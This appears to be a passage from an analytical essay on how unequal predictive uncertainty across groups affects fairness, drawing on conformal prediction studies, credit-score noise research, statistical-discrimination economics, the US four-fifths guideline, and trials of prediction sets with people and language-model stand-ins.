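Smaller prediction sets sometimes came with lower coverage for one group. Median coverage across the 900 pipelines was 91.2% overall, but 92.7% for non-German men and 88.6% for non-German women. Models that combine many decision trees gave the smallest sets, but their coverage for non-German women was about 2 percentage points lower than that of ordinary logistic regression. A developer who chose the pipeline with the least uncertainty would probably have got one that was overconfident about these women. Leaving all non-German people out of the training data changed the women's coverage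 by only about 0.1 percentage points, so a shortage of similar training cases is unlikely to explain their low coverage.

The percentages for model, scaling and sample size describe how overall set size differs between pipelines, so a developer can't present the width from a single pipeline as the least uncertainty the records allow. The percentages don't show how much of the gap between any two groups a developer could remove, and another country's data might give a different ranking.

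A prediction interval does not reveal this kind of arbitrariness. *When Does Model Multiplicity Affect Prediction Intervals?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied sets of models with nearly the same accuracy and found that, on six standard datasets, the choice among them made no material difference to the width of the intervals. Two equally good models could therefore give a student in B different predictions with the same margin, and neither interval would show that the models disagreed.

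### Uncertainty as a measure of fairness

Most fairness measures compare predictions or errors across groups. Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, propose comparing uncertainty as well. They use a neural network whose weights are partly random, so it can produce several predictions for the same person. For a yes-or-no outcome with M predicted probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on, whose average is P̄, the two kinds of uncertainty are, apart from a constant factor,

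reducible = average of (Pₘ − P̄)²

irreducible = average of Pₘ(1 − Pₘ)

If two draws give probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the reducible part of the uncertainty is 0.09 and the irreducible part is 0.16. If both draws give 0.5, the reducible part is zero and the irreducible part is 0.25. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, but the draws disagree in the first, which suggests that more data might help. The fairness measure is one group's average uncertainty divided by the other's. A ratio of 1 counts as perfectly fair, and Kuzucu and colleagues treat ratios outside 0.8 to 1.2 as unfair.

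They show with artificial data that these ratios can't be inferred from the usual measures. In one dataset, the model was 95% accurate in both groups and passed every conventional test, but its irreducible uncertainty was 4.7 times as high in one group. In another, the uncertainties were about equal, but accuracy was 74% in one group and 93% in the other. An auditor who used only one kind of measure would have missed the difference in one of the datasets.

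Their results for COMPAS, a dataset of American offenders that researchers use to predict reoffending, are harder to interpret. The error rate was 30% for Black defendants and 32% for white defendants. Reducible uncertainty was 1.55 times as high for Black defendants and irreducible uncertainty 1.46 times as high, even though the data contained more Black defendants. But the model itself produced these uncertainty estimates, and the model was overconfident. The figures seem to use a scale on which a coin toss scores 0.5, and on that scale a model with accurate probabilities can't have an error rate above its average uncertainty. Average uncertainty was 0.23 for Black defendants and 0.16 for white defendants, below the error rate for each group. Much of the apparent difference in uncertainty may therefore reflect the model's greater overconfidence about white defendants.

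The reducible part was also less than 1% of the total in both groups, but developers may still be able to improve the predictions by more than this suggests. The method measures only disagreement among versions of one network trained on 14 recorded features, and none of the versions has the information those features leave out.

A more basic objection is that the measure defines a model as unfair whenever its uncertainty differs between groups, as it does for groups A and B, whatever the cause. The measure is useful for finding a gap, but someone still has to explain the gap and decide whether it is unfair.

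### Noise in American credit scores

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) traced such a gap in detail. Credit scores are supposed to predict whether a borrower will default (fall seriously behind on payments). The researchers linked the credit records of 50 million Americans to data on property, income and mortgage lenders, and estimated each person's race or ethnicity from name and address. They then measured how well a widely used score predicted default among mortgage applicants.

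Nobody can observe how rejected applicants would have handled the mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson looked at whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, in the following two years. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who defaulted had a worse score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

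To find the cause, they built their own models from up to 219 items in the credit reports of 364,979 applicants. The gap in accuracy barely changed when they trained a separate model for each group or gave the smaller group more weight, so neither an overly simple model nor a shortage of training cases can be the main explanation. The same kind of credit file seems to mean much the same thing in every group, but minority and low-income applicants more often have the less informative kinds.

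The score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with only one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. It was also less accurate for people who had defaulted before. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, Blattner explains that a single default several years ago may not reveal much about the future of someone with little else on record. When the researchers sorted applicants into nine types of file, differences in the groups' mix of types accounted for 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants. The rest of the gap was concentrated among people with no previous default. Some lenders may not report missed payments, or these borrowers' incomes may be more volatile, which would make default harder to predict from any file. Adding payday loan records did not narrow the gap.

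Blattner and Nelson then estimated the noise's effects, which required knowing how much lenders learn from all their information, including what isn't in the score. American regulators periodically examine how well banks serve poorer areas, and banks approve more loans there shortly before an examination. The extra borrowers are people whom the bank would otherwise have narrowly rejected. The more their default rate exceeds the average borrower's, the better the bank is at telling risks apart. Combining this evidence with the link between scores and defaults, Blattner and Nelson estimated that the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that of the noise in other applicants' scores.

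A simulation reduced this noise to the level for other applicants without changing anyone's actual risk. Approvals of minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half of the approval gap. Nearly half of the increase came from fewer rejections of people whom a fully informed lender would have accepted. For low-income applicants, the same change raised approvals by only 0.8 points, partly because better information also led lenders to reject risky applicants they had been accepting by mistake. The abstract's claim that equal precision would roughly halve the disparities fits approvals of minority applicants much better than those of low-income applicants. The estimates also depend on a model in which noise is normally distributed, lenders just break even, and every lender knows how noisy each group's scores are.

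Credit scores can be systematically wrong about a group as well as noisy. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, differences in scores between racial groups understate the differences in later missed payments. Yet among people with spotless records before and after age 25, Black consumers' scores at that age were more than 30 points lower, on average, than white consumers' scores. The first finding suggests that scores are too high for Black consumers, and the second suggests that they are too low. Noise can produce both patterns when groups differ in average risk, because an imprecise score can't fully separate reliable people from others whose records look similar. Blattner and Nelson's simulations also show that noise alone can produce unequal default rates at the same score.

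### Who is answerable for the uncertainty?

On the most lenient view, a developer is responsible only for uncertainty that it could reduce with little work or money. The university would have no excuse for keeping an overly simple model if a few days' work would improve it, but it could decline to design a new questionnaire. One reason for this view is that money spent on better predictions for B can't be spent on teaching B. However, how much work or money an improvement takes depends on earlier choices. Predictions for A are easy to improve because the university already has a questionnaire that works for A, and it may have one only because it tested its questions mostly on A. The view also rewards developers for not investigating the cause of the uncertainty, since nobody can know that a remedy is easy until someone has done so.

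On a stricter view, developers are answerable for all reducible uncertainty. In the technical sense of "reducible", this is too narrow, because the effects of the bad questionnaire count as irreducible and developers would not have to answer for them. If the word instead covers any uncertainty that new records could remove, the view is too broad, because the university could nearly always learn more by tracking students' sleep, reading their messages or asking about their parents' debts. Students in B might reasonably prefer a wide interval to such close monitoring, particularly if the university monitored only them. What developers are answerable for should therefore also depend on how intrusive the new records would be and how much they would cost to collect.

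The best position seems to lie between these views. A developer should reduce uncertainty wherever the benefit to the people affected justifies the cost and intrusion, and it should make a reasonable effort to find those cases. More is at stake in a mortgage or a cancer diagnosis than in a forecast of exam scores, so a lender or hospital has to look harder than the university does. But even the university could ask 50 students to repeat a questionnaire. Without that test, it would only be guessing that B's uncertainty is irreducible.

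Responsibility is harder to assign when the records were already incomplete. A software company that builds a credit model this year did not cause the thin files it has to work with, and Blattner and Nelson found that better modelling hardly helps. It would be unreasonable to blame the company for all of the resulting uncertainty. But Blattner and Nelson's finding that the mix of files explains half of the gap between groups doesn't excuse that gap. They write that the finding should draw attention to the history that produced those files.

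Some of that history continues today. Blattner and Nelson describe a possible cycle called "credit score hysteresis", in which people with thin files get fewer loans, so they have fewer chances to build a record of repayment, and their scores stay noisy. A lender could break the cycle for an applicant by making a loan and seeing whether she repays. But it would bear the whole loss if she defaulted, and if she repaid, its competitors could see that on her file too. A single lender therefore has little reason to take that risk, so responsibility for breaking the cycle falls more naturally on lenders collectively or on their regulators.

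Some of the extra uncertainty may come from applicants' circumstances rather than gaps in their credit records. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit and census data for the American population and found that racial and class differences in credit scores come mainly from missed payments that begin in young adulthood. If some of these people miss payments because their work is insecure, a fuller credit file would record the missed payments but would not make the next one much easier to predict. The insecurity may well be unjust, but the complaint is then mostly against employers and governments. The lender is still responsible for stating its uncertainty correctly and for how it treats applicants because of that uncertainty.

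## What happens to the harder-to-predict group when decisions use a cutoff?

Universities, lenders and employers often admit, lend or hire people whose predicted value is above a *cutoff*. A simple cutoff ignores the interval around the prediction, but the weak information that widens the intervals for group B can still harm its students. It also keeps their predictions close to the group's average, so few of them reach a high cutoff, however able they are.

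### Why weak information pulls predictions towards the average

Consider a student whose true score, the one she will actually earn next year, is a. If her group has an average of μ and an explained share of γ, then

expected prediction = (1 − γ)μ + γa

The formula follows from the slope of the line that gives the average prediction for each true score. That slope is the covariance of the predictions and true scores divided by the variance of the true scores. A true score is a prediction plus a residual, and the residuals are uncorrelated with the predictions, so the covariance equals the variance of the predictions. That variance is γ times the variance of the true scores, so the slope is γ. A student whose true score is a − μ points above her group's average therefore gets a prediction that is, on average, only γ(a − μ) points above it. Adding μ and rearranging gives the formula, which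 holds at every score if the predictions and residuals are normally distributed.

Statisticians call this pull towards the average *shrinkage*. The prediction equals the true score when γ is 1 and the group's average when γ is 0. For students who will score 65, the average prediction is 62 in A and 56 in B. For those who will score 35, it is 38 in A and 44 in B.

Shrinkage appears only when an analyst sorts students by the score they later earn. Nobody can do that when making the decision, so shrinkage is not a systematic error.

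### One cutoff for two equally able groups

Suppose the university admits every student with a predicted score of at least 60. The predictions have a standard deviation of 8.9 in A and 6.3 in B, so the cutoff is 1.12 standard deviations above the average prediction in A and 1.58 in B. As a result, 13.2% of A and 5.7% of B are admitted, although the groups are equally able.

| Of every 1,000 students | Group A | Group B |
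|---|---|---|
| Will truly score 60 or more | 159 | 159 |
| Pass the cutoff | 132 | 57 |
| Pass and score 60 or more | 102 | 36 |
| Pass but score below 60 | 30 | 21 |
| Fail the cutoff but score 60 or more | 57 | 123 |

The university turns away more than twice as many strong students from B as from A. A student who will truly score 65 has a 69% chance of passing if she is in A and a 21% chance if she is in B. Her predicted score averages 62 in A, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and 56 in B, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points.

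The students from B who pass also do slightly worse later, averaging 62.7 against 64.5 for those from A. Everyone faced the same cutoff, and the averages differ because more of A's predictions lie far above 60. An admissions officer who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that the university had been lenient towards B.

The size and direction of the gap depend on where the cutoff falls.

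| Cutoff | Pass rate in A | Pass rate in B | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 87% | 94% | 0.92 |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 54 | 33% | 26% | 0.81 |
| 60 | 13.2% | 5.7% | 0.43 |
| 70 | 1.3% | 0.08% | 0.06 |

With a cutoff of 40, students in B pass more often because few of their predictions are very low. A student who will actually score 35 has a 31% chance of passing in A and a 79% chance in B. Whether this helps them depends on what the cutoff is for. If the university offers extra teaching to everyone with a prediction below 40, it reaches 13.2% of A and 5.7% of B, and misses most of the students in B who need help. Members of the less predictable group are less likely to receive anything reserved for people with extreme predictions, whether that is a scholarship, a remedial class or a penalty.

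Groups with equal pass rates can also have unequal error rates. With a cutoff of 50, half of each group passes, but a student who will score 55 has an 84% chance of passing in group A and a 66% chance in group B.

A cautious university might admit only students whose 90% prediction interval has a lower end of at least 45. Students in A would then need a prediction of about 52.4, and students in B would need 57.7. This rule admits 40% of A and 11% of B. If everyone needed 52.4, 35% of B would be admitted, so most of the gap comes from counting the width of the interval against B's students. The rule limits every admitted student's risk of scoring below 45 to 5%, which may be reasonable if such a score would mean failing an expensive course. But it also places the whole burden of the university's uncertainty on the applicants.

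These results assume that the university's predictions allow for how weak its information about B is. If it ranks students by raw test scores instead, B can have the higher pass rate. Suppose each student takes one test, and the result is the true score plus random noise, with γ still 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B. The noise spreads B's results out more, so 26% of B and 19% of A pass by scoring 60 or more, partly because more of B's weaker students are lucky. The true scores of those who pass average 57.8 in B and 62.9 in A. But as with the predictions, a strong student is less likely to pass in B than in A. For a student with a true score of 65, the chance is 66% in B and 84% in A.

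### How economists came to the question

Economists studied this problem in the 1970s. In *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972), Edmund Phelps considered employers who cannot observe a worker's skill and rely on a test score and the worker's group. Aigner and Cain restated his model and disputed its implications in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977). In the model, the test score is skill plus random error. An employer's best estimate of skill is a weighted average of the worker's score and the group's average, and the weight on the score is the test's reliability, γ.

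For most of his article, Phelps assumed that Black workers had lower average ability than white workers, that their ability varied more and that the test was equally noisy for both. The last two assumptions make the test more reliable for Black workers, which Aigner and Cain found implausible. They pointed to evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, used for American college admissions, predicted grades less reliably for Black students. They also noted that Black workers' pay fell further behind white workers' pay as schooling and experience increased, whereas Phelps's assumptions implied that the gap should narrow. They therefore concentrated on the case where both groups have the same average ability but the test is less reliable for Black workers, as in the example of A and B.

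Aigner and Cain concluded that unequal reliability is not in itself economic discrimination. They define labour-market discrimination against a group as average pay that is out of proportion to the group's average productivity. Suppose an employer hires everyone in A and B and pays each person their predicted score. On average, a person with a true score of 65 earns 6 points less in B than in A, while a person with a true score of 35 earns 6 points more. These differences cancel out across the group, so average pay is 50 in both A and B.

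This conclusion depends on judging fairness by group averages. The person in B with a true score of 65 does not benefit when someone else is overpaid. Aigner and Cain accept that equally able people will be paid differently as long as tests are imperfect, and they regard this as inevitable within any group. But the underpaid person in B has lower expected pay than an equally able person in A because the test is less reliable for her group. Their definition establishes that B as a whole does not lose money, but this does not resolve her complaint.

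### Employers who dislike risk

The averages stop being equal once employers mind uncertainty. Aigner and Cain consider an employer who values a worker at

expected productivity − k × variance of the residuals

where k measures dislike of risk. The variance of the residuals is 20 in A and 60 in B. If k is 0.05, the employer deducts 1 point for everyone in A and 3 points for everyone in B. Average pay is then 49 in A and 47 in B, although the groups are equally productive. Aigner and Cain call this economic discrimination, even though the employer has no prejudice against B and the cause is an inadequate test. They acknowledge a possible reply, that being easy to assess is part of a worker's value to an employer. On that view pay matches value and there is no discrimination, but they prefer to keep the word.

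They doubted that the effect was large. A big firm can absorb a few disappointing hires because others will do better than expected. Employers who mind risk less would hire the undervalued workers and bid up their wages, and a large discount would make it profitable to develop a better test. They thought the pay gap between workers with the same schooling, perhaps 10% to 30%, was too large for risk aversion to explain. The model also implies that, unless the discount is very large, the lowest scorers in B should earn more than people in A with the same scores, but they knew of no data showing this.

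In *Statistical Discrimination in Labor Markets*, Dickinson and Oaxaca later used a laboratory experiment to test whether employers penalize variance. They ran seven sessions, each with five participants playing employers and ten playing workers. Employers and workers bargained over wages, and each employer earned one experimental dollar per unit of output, minus the wage. Workers produced 3 units on average in every condition, but in three of the four conditions a random draw after hiring decided the exact output. The 35 employers made 560 wage contracts.

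| A worker's output | Variance | Chance of output below 3 | Wage compared with certain output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 0 | 0% | – |
| 3 with a 60% chance; 1, 2, 4 or 5 with a 10% chance each | 1 | 20% | 2.9 cents lower (not significant) |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, equally likely | 2 | 40% | 7.8 cents lower |
| 2 or 4, equally likely | 1 | 50% | 11.5 cents lower |

Wages averaged about 65 cents when output was certain. The largest drop in wages did not come with the largest variance in output. When Dickinson and Oaxaca separated the measures of risk statistically, variance had no detectable effect in the full sample, but a higher chance of below-average output lowered wages. They had not planned to test for this effect when they designed the experiment, and it came mainly from the 15 male employers. The 20 female employers did not pay significantly less when output was uncertain.

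The experiment provides little support for the theory of risk aversion for groups A and B. Half of the students in each group score below their prediction, however wide the interval, so an employer who cared only about the chance of a student doing so would treat the groups alike. The width would matter to an employer who needed a fixed level of performance, such as a score of 60. Among students with a prediction of 62, 33% in A and 40% in B score below 60.

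Each condition in that experiment also had only one kind of worker. Dickinson and Oaxaca let two groups compete for the same jobs in a later experiment, reported in *Wages, Employment, and Statistical Discrimination* (2014). They found some evidence of lower wages for workers whose productivity varied more, but those workers were also less likely to be unemployed, so wages alone would have overstated their disadvantage.

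### Employers who hire only from the top

The argument that gains and losses cancel out also requires the employer to hire everyone. If it hires only people with high scores, the members of B who would have gained from shrinkage are not hired. Aigner and Cain give an extreme example in which a test predicts productivity perfectly for white workers and not at all for Black workers, and the minimum wage equals the average worker's productivity. Employers can identify and hire the more productive half of the white workers. Every Black worker has the same expected productivity, equal to the minimum wage, so after hiring costs, employing any of them would lose money. Aigner and Cain thought this model fitted college admissions better than most jobs.

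An earlier draft, Aigner and Cain's *A Statistical Theory of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1974), uses two standards. Employers discriminate in their practices if they don't hire and pay people according to expected productivity. The market's outcomes are discriminatory if a group's total pay is out of proportion to what it can produce. Hiring from the top can meet the first standard and fail the second. The same is true of the university's cutoff of 60, which treats equal predictions equally but admits fewer than half as many students from B.

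In 1978, Borjas and Goldberg, in *Biased Screening and Discrimination in the Labor Market*, worked out what selective hiring does to wages. In their model, a firm pays to test each applicant, hires everyone who passes and pays one wage to all those it hires from a group. Competition between firms then sets

wage = average productivity of those who pass − cost of one test ÷ share who pass

In one example, each group has four applicants, two of them qualified. Both qualified white applicants pass the test, but the two Black applicants who pass are one qualified and one unqualified. Half of each group passes, so the testing cost per hire is the same. However, all of the white hires are qualified and only half of the Black hires are, so Black workers are paid a lower wage.

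Groups A and B differ in both parts of the wage formula. With a cutoff of 60, people who pass score 64.5 on average in A and 62.7 in B. A firm must test about 8 people from A for each one it hires, and about 18 from B. If a test costs as much as 0.1 points of output, the wage is 63.7 in A and 60.9 in B. About two-thirds of that gap comes from B's lower average score and the rest from the extra testing B requires.

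A biased test doesn't always lower the quality of the people hired. Borjas and Goldberg describe a test that is equally predictive for both groups but harsher on Black applicants. Only one of the two qualified Black applicants passes, while both qualified white applicants and one unqualified white applicant pass. All of the Black workers hired are qualified, compared with two-thirds of the white workers. Comparing wages inside the firm would understate the discrimination, because the Black workers are more productive on average than their white colleagues.

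### When the groups' averages differ

A group with a lower average can also be at a disadvantage when predictions are equally precise for both groups. Suppose group D has a mean of 45 and the same standard deviation and explained share as A. A student in D with a true score of 65 gets an average prediction of 61 and has a 60% probability of passing the cutoff of 60. A student in A with the same true score gets an average prediction of 62 and has a 69% probability of passing. For students with the same true score, the gap between the average predictions is (1 − γ) times the gap between the group averages, so it grows as the information gets weaker. If γ fell to 0.4 in both groups, the probabilities would be 8% in D and 21% in A.

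Aigner and Cain recognized that when ability is measured equally reliably for both groups, a worker from the lower-average group earns less than an equally able worker from the other group, whatever their ability. They did not count this as economic discrimination by employers, because each group's average pay still matches its average productivity, but they called the inequality "profoundly disturbing". They thought discrimination in schooling could produce the lower average.

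Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, shows that ignoring group membership may not solve the problem for employers. In the model, a lender predicts repayment from financial records without seeing an applicant's group. The records fully account for the difference in average repayment between the groups, so learning the group would not change any prediction. The predictions still shrink towards each group's own average, because people in the lower-average group tend to have records associated with lower repayment.

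Reich also proves a more general theorem that requires no normal distributions. Let L be the group in which a smaller share of people would repay, and H the other. Suppose the lender makes some mistakes of both kinds in each group, by rejecting people who would repay and accepting people who would not. For creditworthy people in L to have at least as good a chance of a loan as those in H, at least one of two conditions must hold:

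- L makes up a larger share of the people accepted than of the people who would repay.
- The lender's decisions are more accurate for L. Rejections must be correct more often than in H, and acceptances at least as often.

The proof starts from an identity:

chance that a creditworthy person is accepted = share of acceptances that are correct × acceptance rate ÷ share who would repay

If L is not over-represented among the people accepted, its acceptance rate divided by the share of its members who would repay is no higher than the same ratio in H. The lender can make up for this only by being right at least as often when it accepts people from L as when it accepts people from H. A similar argument about rejections completes the proof.

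An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose 40% of L and 60% of H would repay, and that 75% of acceptances and 75% of rejections are correct in both groups. The lender must then accept 30% of L and 70% of H. Out of 1,000 people in L, it accepts 225 of the 400 who would repay, or 56%. Out of 1,000 in H, it accepts 525 of the 600 who would repay, or 87.5%. People who would not repay are also more likely to get a loan in H (44%) than in L (12.5%).

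Reich found the same pattern in a simulation based on an American census survey. Its model used people's total assets, total debt and monthly income to predict whether they would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. About 93% of people with education beyond high school paid, compared with 89% of the rest. The model did not use education. Yet at every cutoff, less educated people were less likely to be approved than more educated people, both among those who later paid and among those who did not.

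The predictions in this simulation were very weak. Their average squared error for the less educated group was 0.098, and a lender that gave everyone in that group an 89% chance of paying would have done about as well. The survey records household bills, not loans, and the simulation does not hold accuracy equal across the groups as the invented example does. The simulation is better evidence that a lender can produce the disparity without using group membership than it is of the disparity's size in real lending. Reich proposes better data about the lower-average group as a remedy.

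A group can have both a lower average and weaker information. A student in D with a true score of 65 and an explained share of 0.4 has an 8% chance of passing, while a student in A with the same true score and an explained share of 0.8 has a 69% chance. Minority mortgage applicants in Blattner and Nelson's study were in a similar position if their scores were lower on average as well as noisier.

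### The four-fifths guideline

American employment law has a measure based directly on selection rates. In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under their four-fifths guideline, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the university were an employer with a cutoff of 60, B's rate of 5.7% would be 0.43 of A's 13.2%, well below the 0.8 threshold.

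The same predictions would meet the guideline with a cutoff of 54 or lower, although the model would be no more precise. At a cutoff of 50 the ratio is 1.00, yet strong students in B still have a lower chance of selection than equally strong students in A. If the employer ranked people by the raw test scores described earlier, the ratio would be 0.70, and A would appear to be the disadvantaged group. A selection ratio therefore can't measure unequal uncertainty, though it can reveal one of the effects.

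Failing the guideline doesn't make a procedure unlawful. The employer can defend it with evidence that it predicts job performance. In such a case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids employment discrimination, a worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, meaning that it disproportionately affects a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

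An employer using the model for A and B would have a good defence, because the predictions correlate with later scores at 0.89 in A and 0.63 in B. The worker's best answer might be to point to the second test, which raises B's explained share to 0.6. With that test, 9.8% of B would pass the cutoff of 60, and the ratio of B's pass rate to A's would rise to 0.75, still below four-fifths.

The federal government moved to abandon the guidelines in 2026. On June 9, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they were unconstitutional, but noted that they were still in effect. Its main objection is that employers will make decisions based on race to avoid liability for unequal results. It would presume that aptitude tests and similar requirements are job-related, and would impose liability only for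 irrational or arbitrary practices with "no plausible job-relatedness". A far weaker model than the one for A and B could meet that standard.

According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former agency leaders disagreed, arguing that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on intentional discrimination and disparate impact as compatible. They also objected that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined.

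The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, removed references to the guidelines from its regulations effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, also planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review.

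Rescission would not change Title VII itself. Congress wrote the disparate-impact framework into the statute in 1991, and National Law Review notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies could still use it. A rejected applicant from group B could still bring a case over the ratio of 0.43, but she would have no current EEOC four-fifths guideline to help her persuade a court that the gap was large enough to matter.

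## What happens when people see the intervals or uncertain cases are set aside?

Many organisations show the model's uncertainty to a person who makes the decision, or use the model to decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a person, instead of applying a cutoff to everyone. Both practices account for the uncertainty, but members of the less predictable group may still get less help from the model or wait longer for an answer.

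### A trial with 600 participants

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether prediction sets help people judge every group equally well. They ran randomized trials of three tasks, with 200 participants in each, and preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

In the image task, participants saw a photograph for one second and chose the person's occupation from 20 options. The photographs were grouped by the person's apparent age: under 25, 25 to 65, over 65 or unknown. In the text task, participants read a short biography of a man or a woman and chose one of ten occupations. In the audio task, they heard a male or female actor speak a short phrase and chose one of eight emotions. Each participant practised on 20 examples and then gave 50 answers that counted, for a total of 30,000 across all participants. They learned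 the correct answer after each one.

Each task had four arms of 50 participants. One arm had no help. The other three saw prediction sets from the same model, all aiming for 90% coverage, and were told that coverage. One of these arms got sets from pooled calibration and another from group-wise calibration. The last got sets with a fixed average size, which list every label whose probability exceeds a single cutoff. The researchers chose the cutoff to fix the average size over all cases, so the average within each group could still differ.

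The measure of *disparate impact* compares gains. For each group, Cresswell and colleagues subtracted participants' accuracy without help from their accuracy with the sets, then took the difference between the largest and smallest gain. If the sets raise accuracy by 8 points for photographs of younger people and 1 point for photographs of older people, the disparate impact is 7 points. The formal analysis uses odds, because they are easier to adjust for the difficulty of each example:

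odds ratio for a group = odds of a correct answer with sets ÷ odds without them

ratio between groups = largest odds ratio ÷ smallest odds ratio

A ratio of 1 between groups means the sets helped equally with every group. In the table, the coverage gap and size gap are the largest differences in coverage and set size between any two groups.

| Task and method | Coverage gap (points) | Size gap (labels) | Ratio between groups |
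|---|---|---|---|
| Images, pooled | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Images, group-wise | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Images, fixed average size | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Text, pooled | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Text, group-wise | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Text, fixed average size | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Audio, pooled | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Audio, group-wise | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| Audio, fixed average size | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |

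Group-wise calibration brought coverage close to equal, as intended, but made the sets much longer for some groups than for others. In all three tasks, the gains in accuracy were also less equal than with pooled calibration. In the image task, group-wise sets multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.37 for pictures of younger people and by 0.91 for pictures of older people. If unaided participants were right 75% of the time for both groups, participants shown the sets would be right about 80% of the time for younger people and 73% for older people.

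The researchers think people benefit from short sets, because a single label is a strong hint and a set of seven still leaves most of the choice to the participant. Gains differed most between groups when the average set size, or the frequency of one-label sets, differed most. Differences in coverage were not clearly related to differences in gains.

### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence against group-wise calibration is stronger than the evidence that set size explains the results. In the text task, the fixed-average-size sets were almost exactly the same size for women and men, yet they produced the most unequal gains. In the image task, these sets had a larger size gap than the pooled sets but a smaller ratio between groups. Across the nine rows of the table, the correlation between the size gap and the ratio is about 0.66, but it drops to about 0.2 without the group-wise image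 sets.

Chance also inflates the ratios. Each is the largest odds ratio divided by the smallest, so it can't be below 1, and random variation makes equal gains look unequal, especially with four groups. In the text and audio tasks, each arm had about 1,250 answers per group. If three-quarters of the answers were correct and all were independent, the standard error of the ratio would be roughly 13%. The audio result of 1.28 would then be borderline significant, and the text result of 1.12 could easily be due to chance.

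The figure for older people, 0.91, is weaker still because only about 160 of the 2,500 answers in each arm of the image task concerned a photograph of an older person. It is compatible with a moderate benefit as well as with harm. Cresswell and colleagues acknowledge that several of their estimates are not significant and rely on the same pattern appearing in all three tasks.

However, the ratios understate the effect of group-wise calibration in one respect. In the text task, pooled sets helped more with biographies of men (odds ratios of 1.63 for men and 1.46 for women), while group-wise sets helped more with biographies of women (1.44 for men and 1.91 for women). By the same rough calculation, this reversal is about three standard errors in size, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

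The trials tested only predictions of categories, so they provide no direct evidence about numerical intervals like those for groups A and B. They also used online participants doing stand-in tasks, rather than doctors or recruiters making real decisions. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of a good decision, as Hullman and colleagues explain. A doctor may be right to test for melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely, because missing a melanoma is more harmful. A prediction set doesn't rank its labels, so the doctor must also decide how to choose among them. Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome might use a long set well, but counting correct labels wouldn't show this.

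Another weakness of a measure based on equal gains is that sets that always listed all 20 occupations would have a disparate impact of zero while helping nobody. The pooled sets did help, but participants read the same claim of 90% coverage for every photograph, although actual coverage differed by 11 points between age groups. A defender of equalized coverage could fairly reply that more equal gains don't justify a false statement, but would then have to accept that correct statements of confidence can leave one group with less of the benefit.

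### Language models in place of participants

Trials with people are expensive, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, replaced the participants with language models, which gave up to 60,000 answers for about a dollar. The models received the task description, the example, the prediction set and the stated coverage, and then chose a label. Cresswell is a coauthor, so the study is not an independent replication.

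To validate the method, the researchers repeated the three tasks and compared the results with the human data. The table shows the percentage obtained by subtracting 1 from the ratio between groups, so a ratio of 1.26 appears as 26%.

| Task | People, pooled | People, group-wise | Language models, pooled | Language models, group-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 26% | 51% | 9.0% | 38% |
| Text | 12% | 33% | 6.9% | 8.1% |
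| Audio | 1.0% | 28% | 11% | 79% |

Group-wise calibration gave less equal gains in every task, for both language models and people. If the language models' ordering in each task were random, it would match the human ordering in all three tasks one time in eight. The sizes of the effects differed widely. In the text task, group-wise calibration added 21 percentage points for people and about one for the language model. The figures also measure slightly different things, because the new analysis adjusts for how often the answers came from the prediction set.

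Liu and colleagues then compared five ways of constructing the sets, and added a task in which a language model predicted the income bracket of people grouped by race. In all four tasks, methods with a smaller size gap tended to give more equal gains, and methods with a smaller coverage gap tended to give less equal ones. The two findings are linked, because the methods that narrowed one gap usually widened the other. With only five methods per task, the study can't establish that size causes the difference, and the researchers describe the relationship as a correlation. One method, which directly limited the size of the sets, gave the most equal gains for images and text but improved accuracy less than the other methods did.

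The human participants could get tired or learn from feedback, but a simulated decision-maker does neither. The simulation also can't show whether a doctor who has met the patient would use the set differently, or whether a recruiter would read a long list as a sign that the applicant is risky. The language models may reproduce stereotypes about age or gender, but these may differ from the stereotypes of the people who would make the decisions. Liu and colleagues recommend the method as a cheap way to decide which human trials to run, which is the only use the validation supports.

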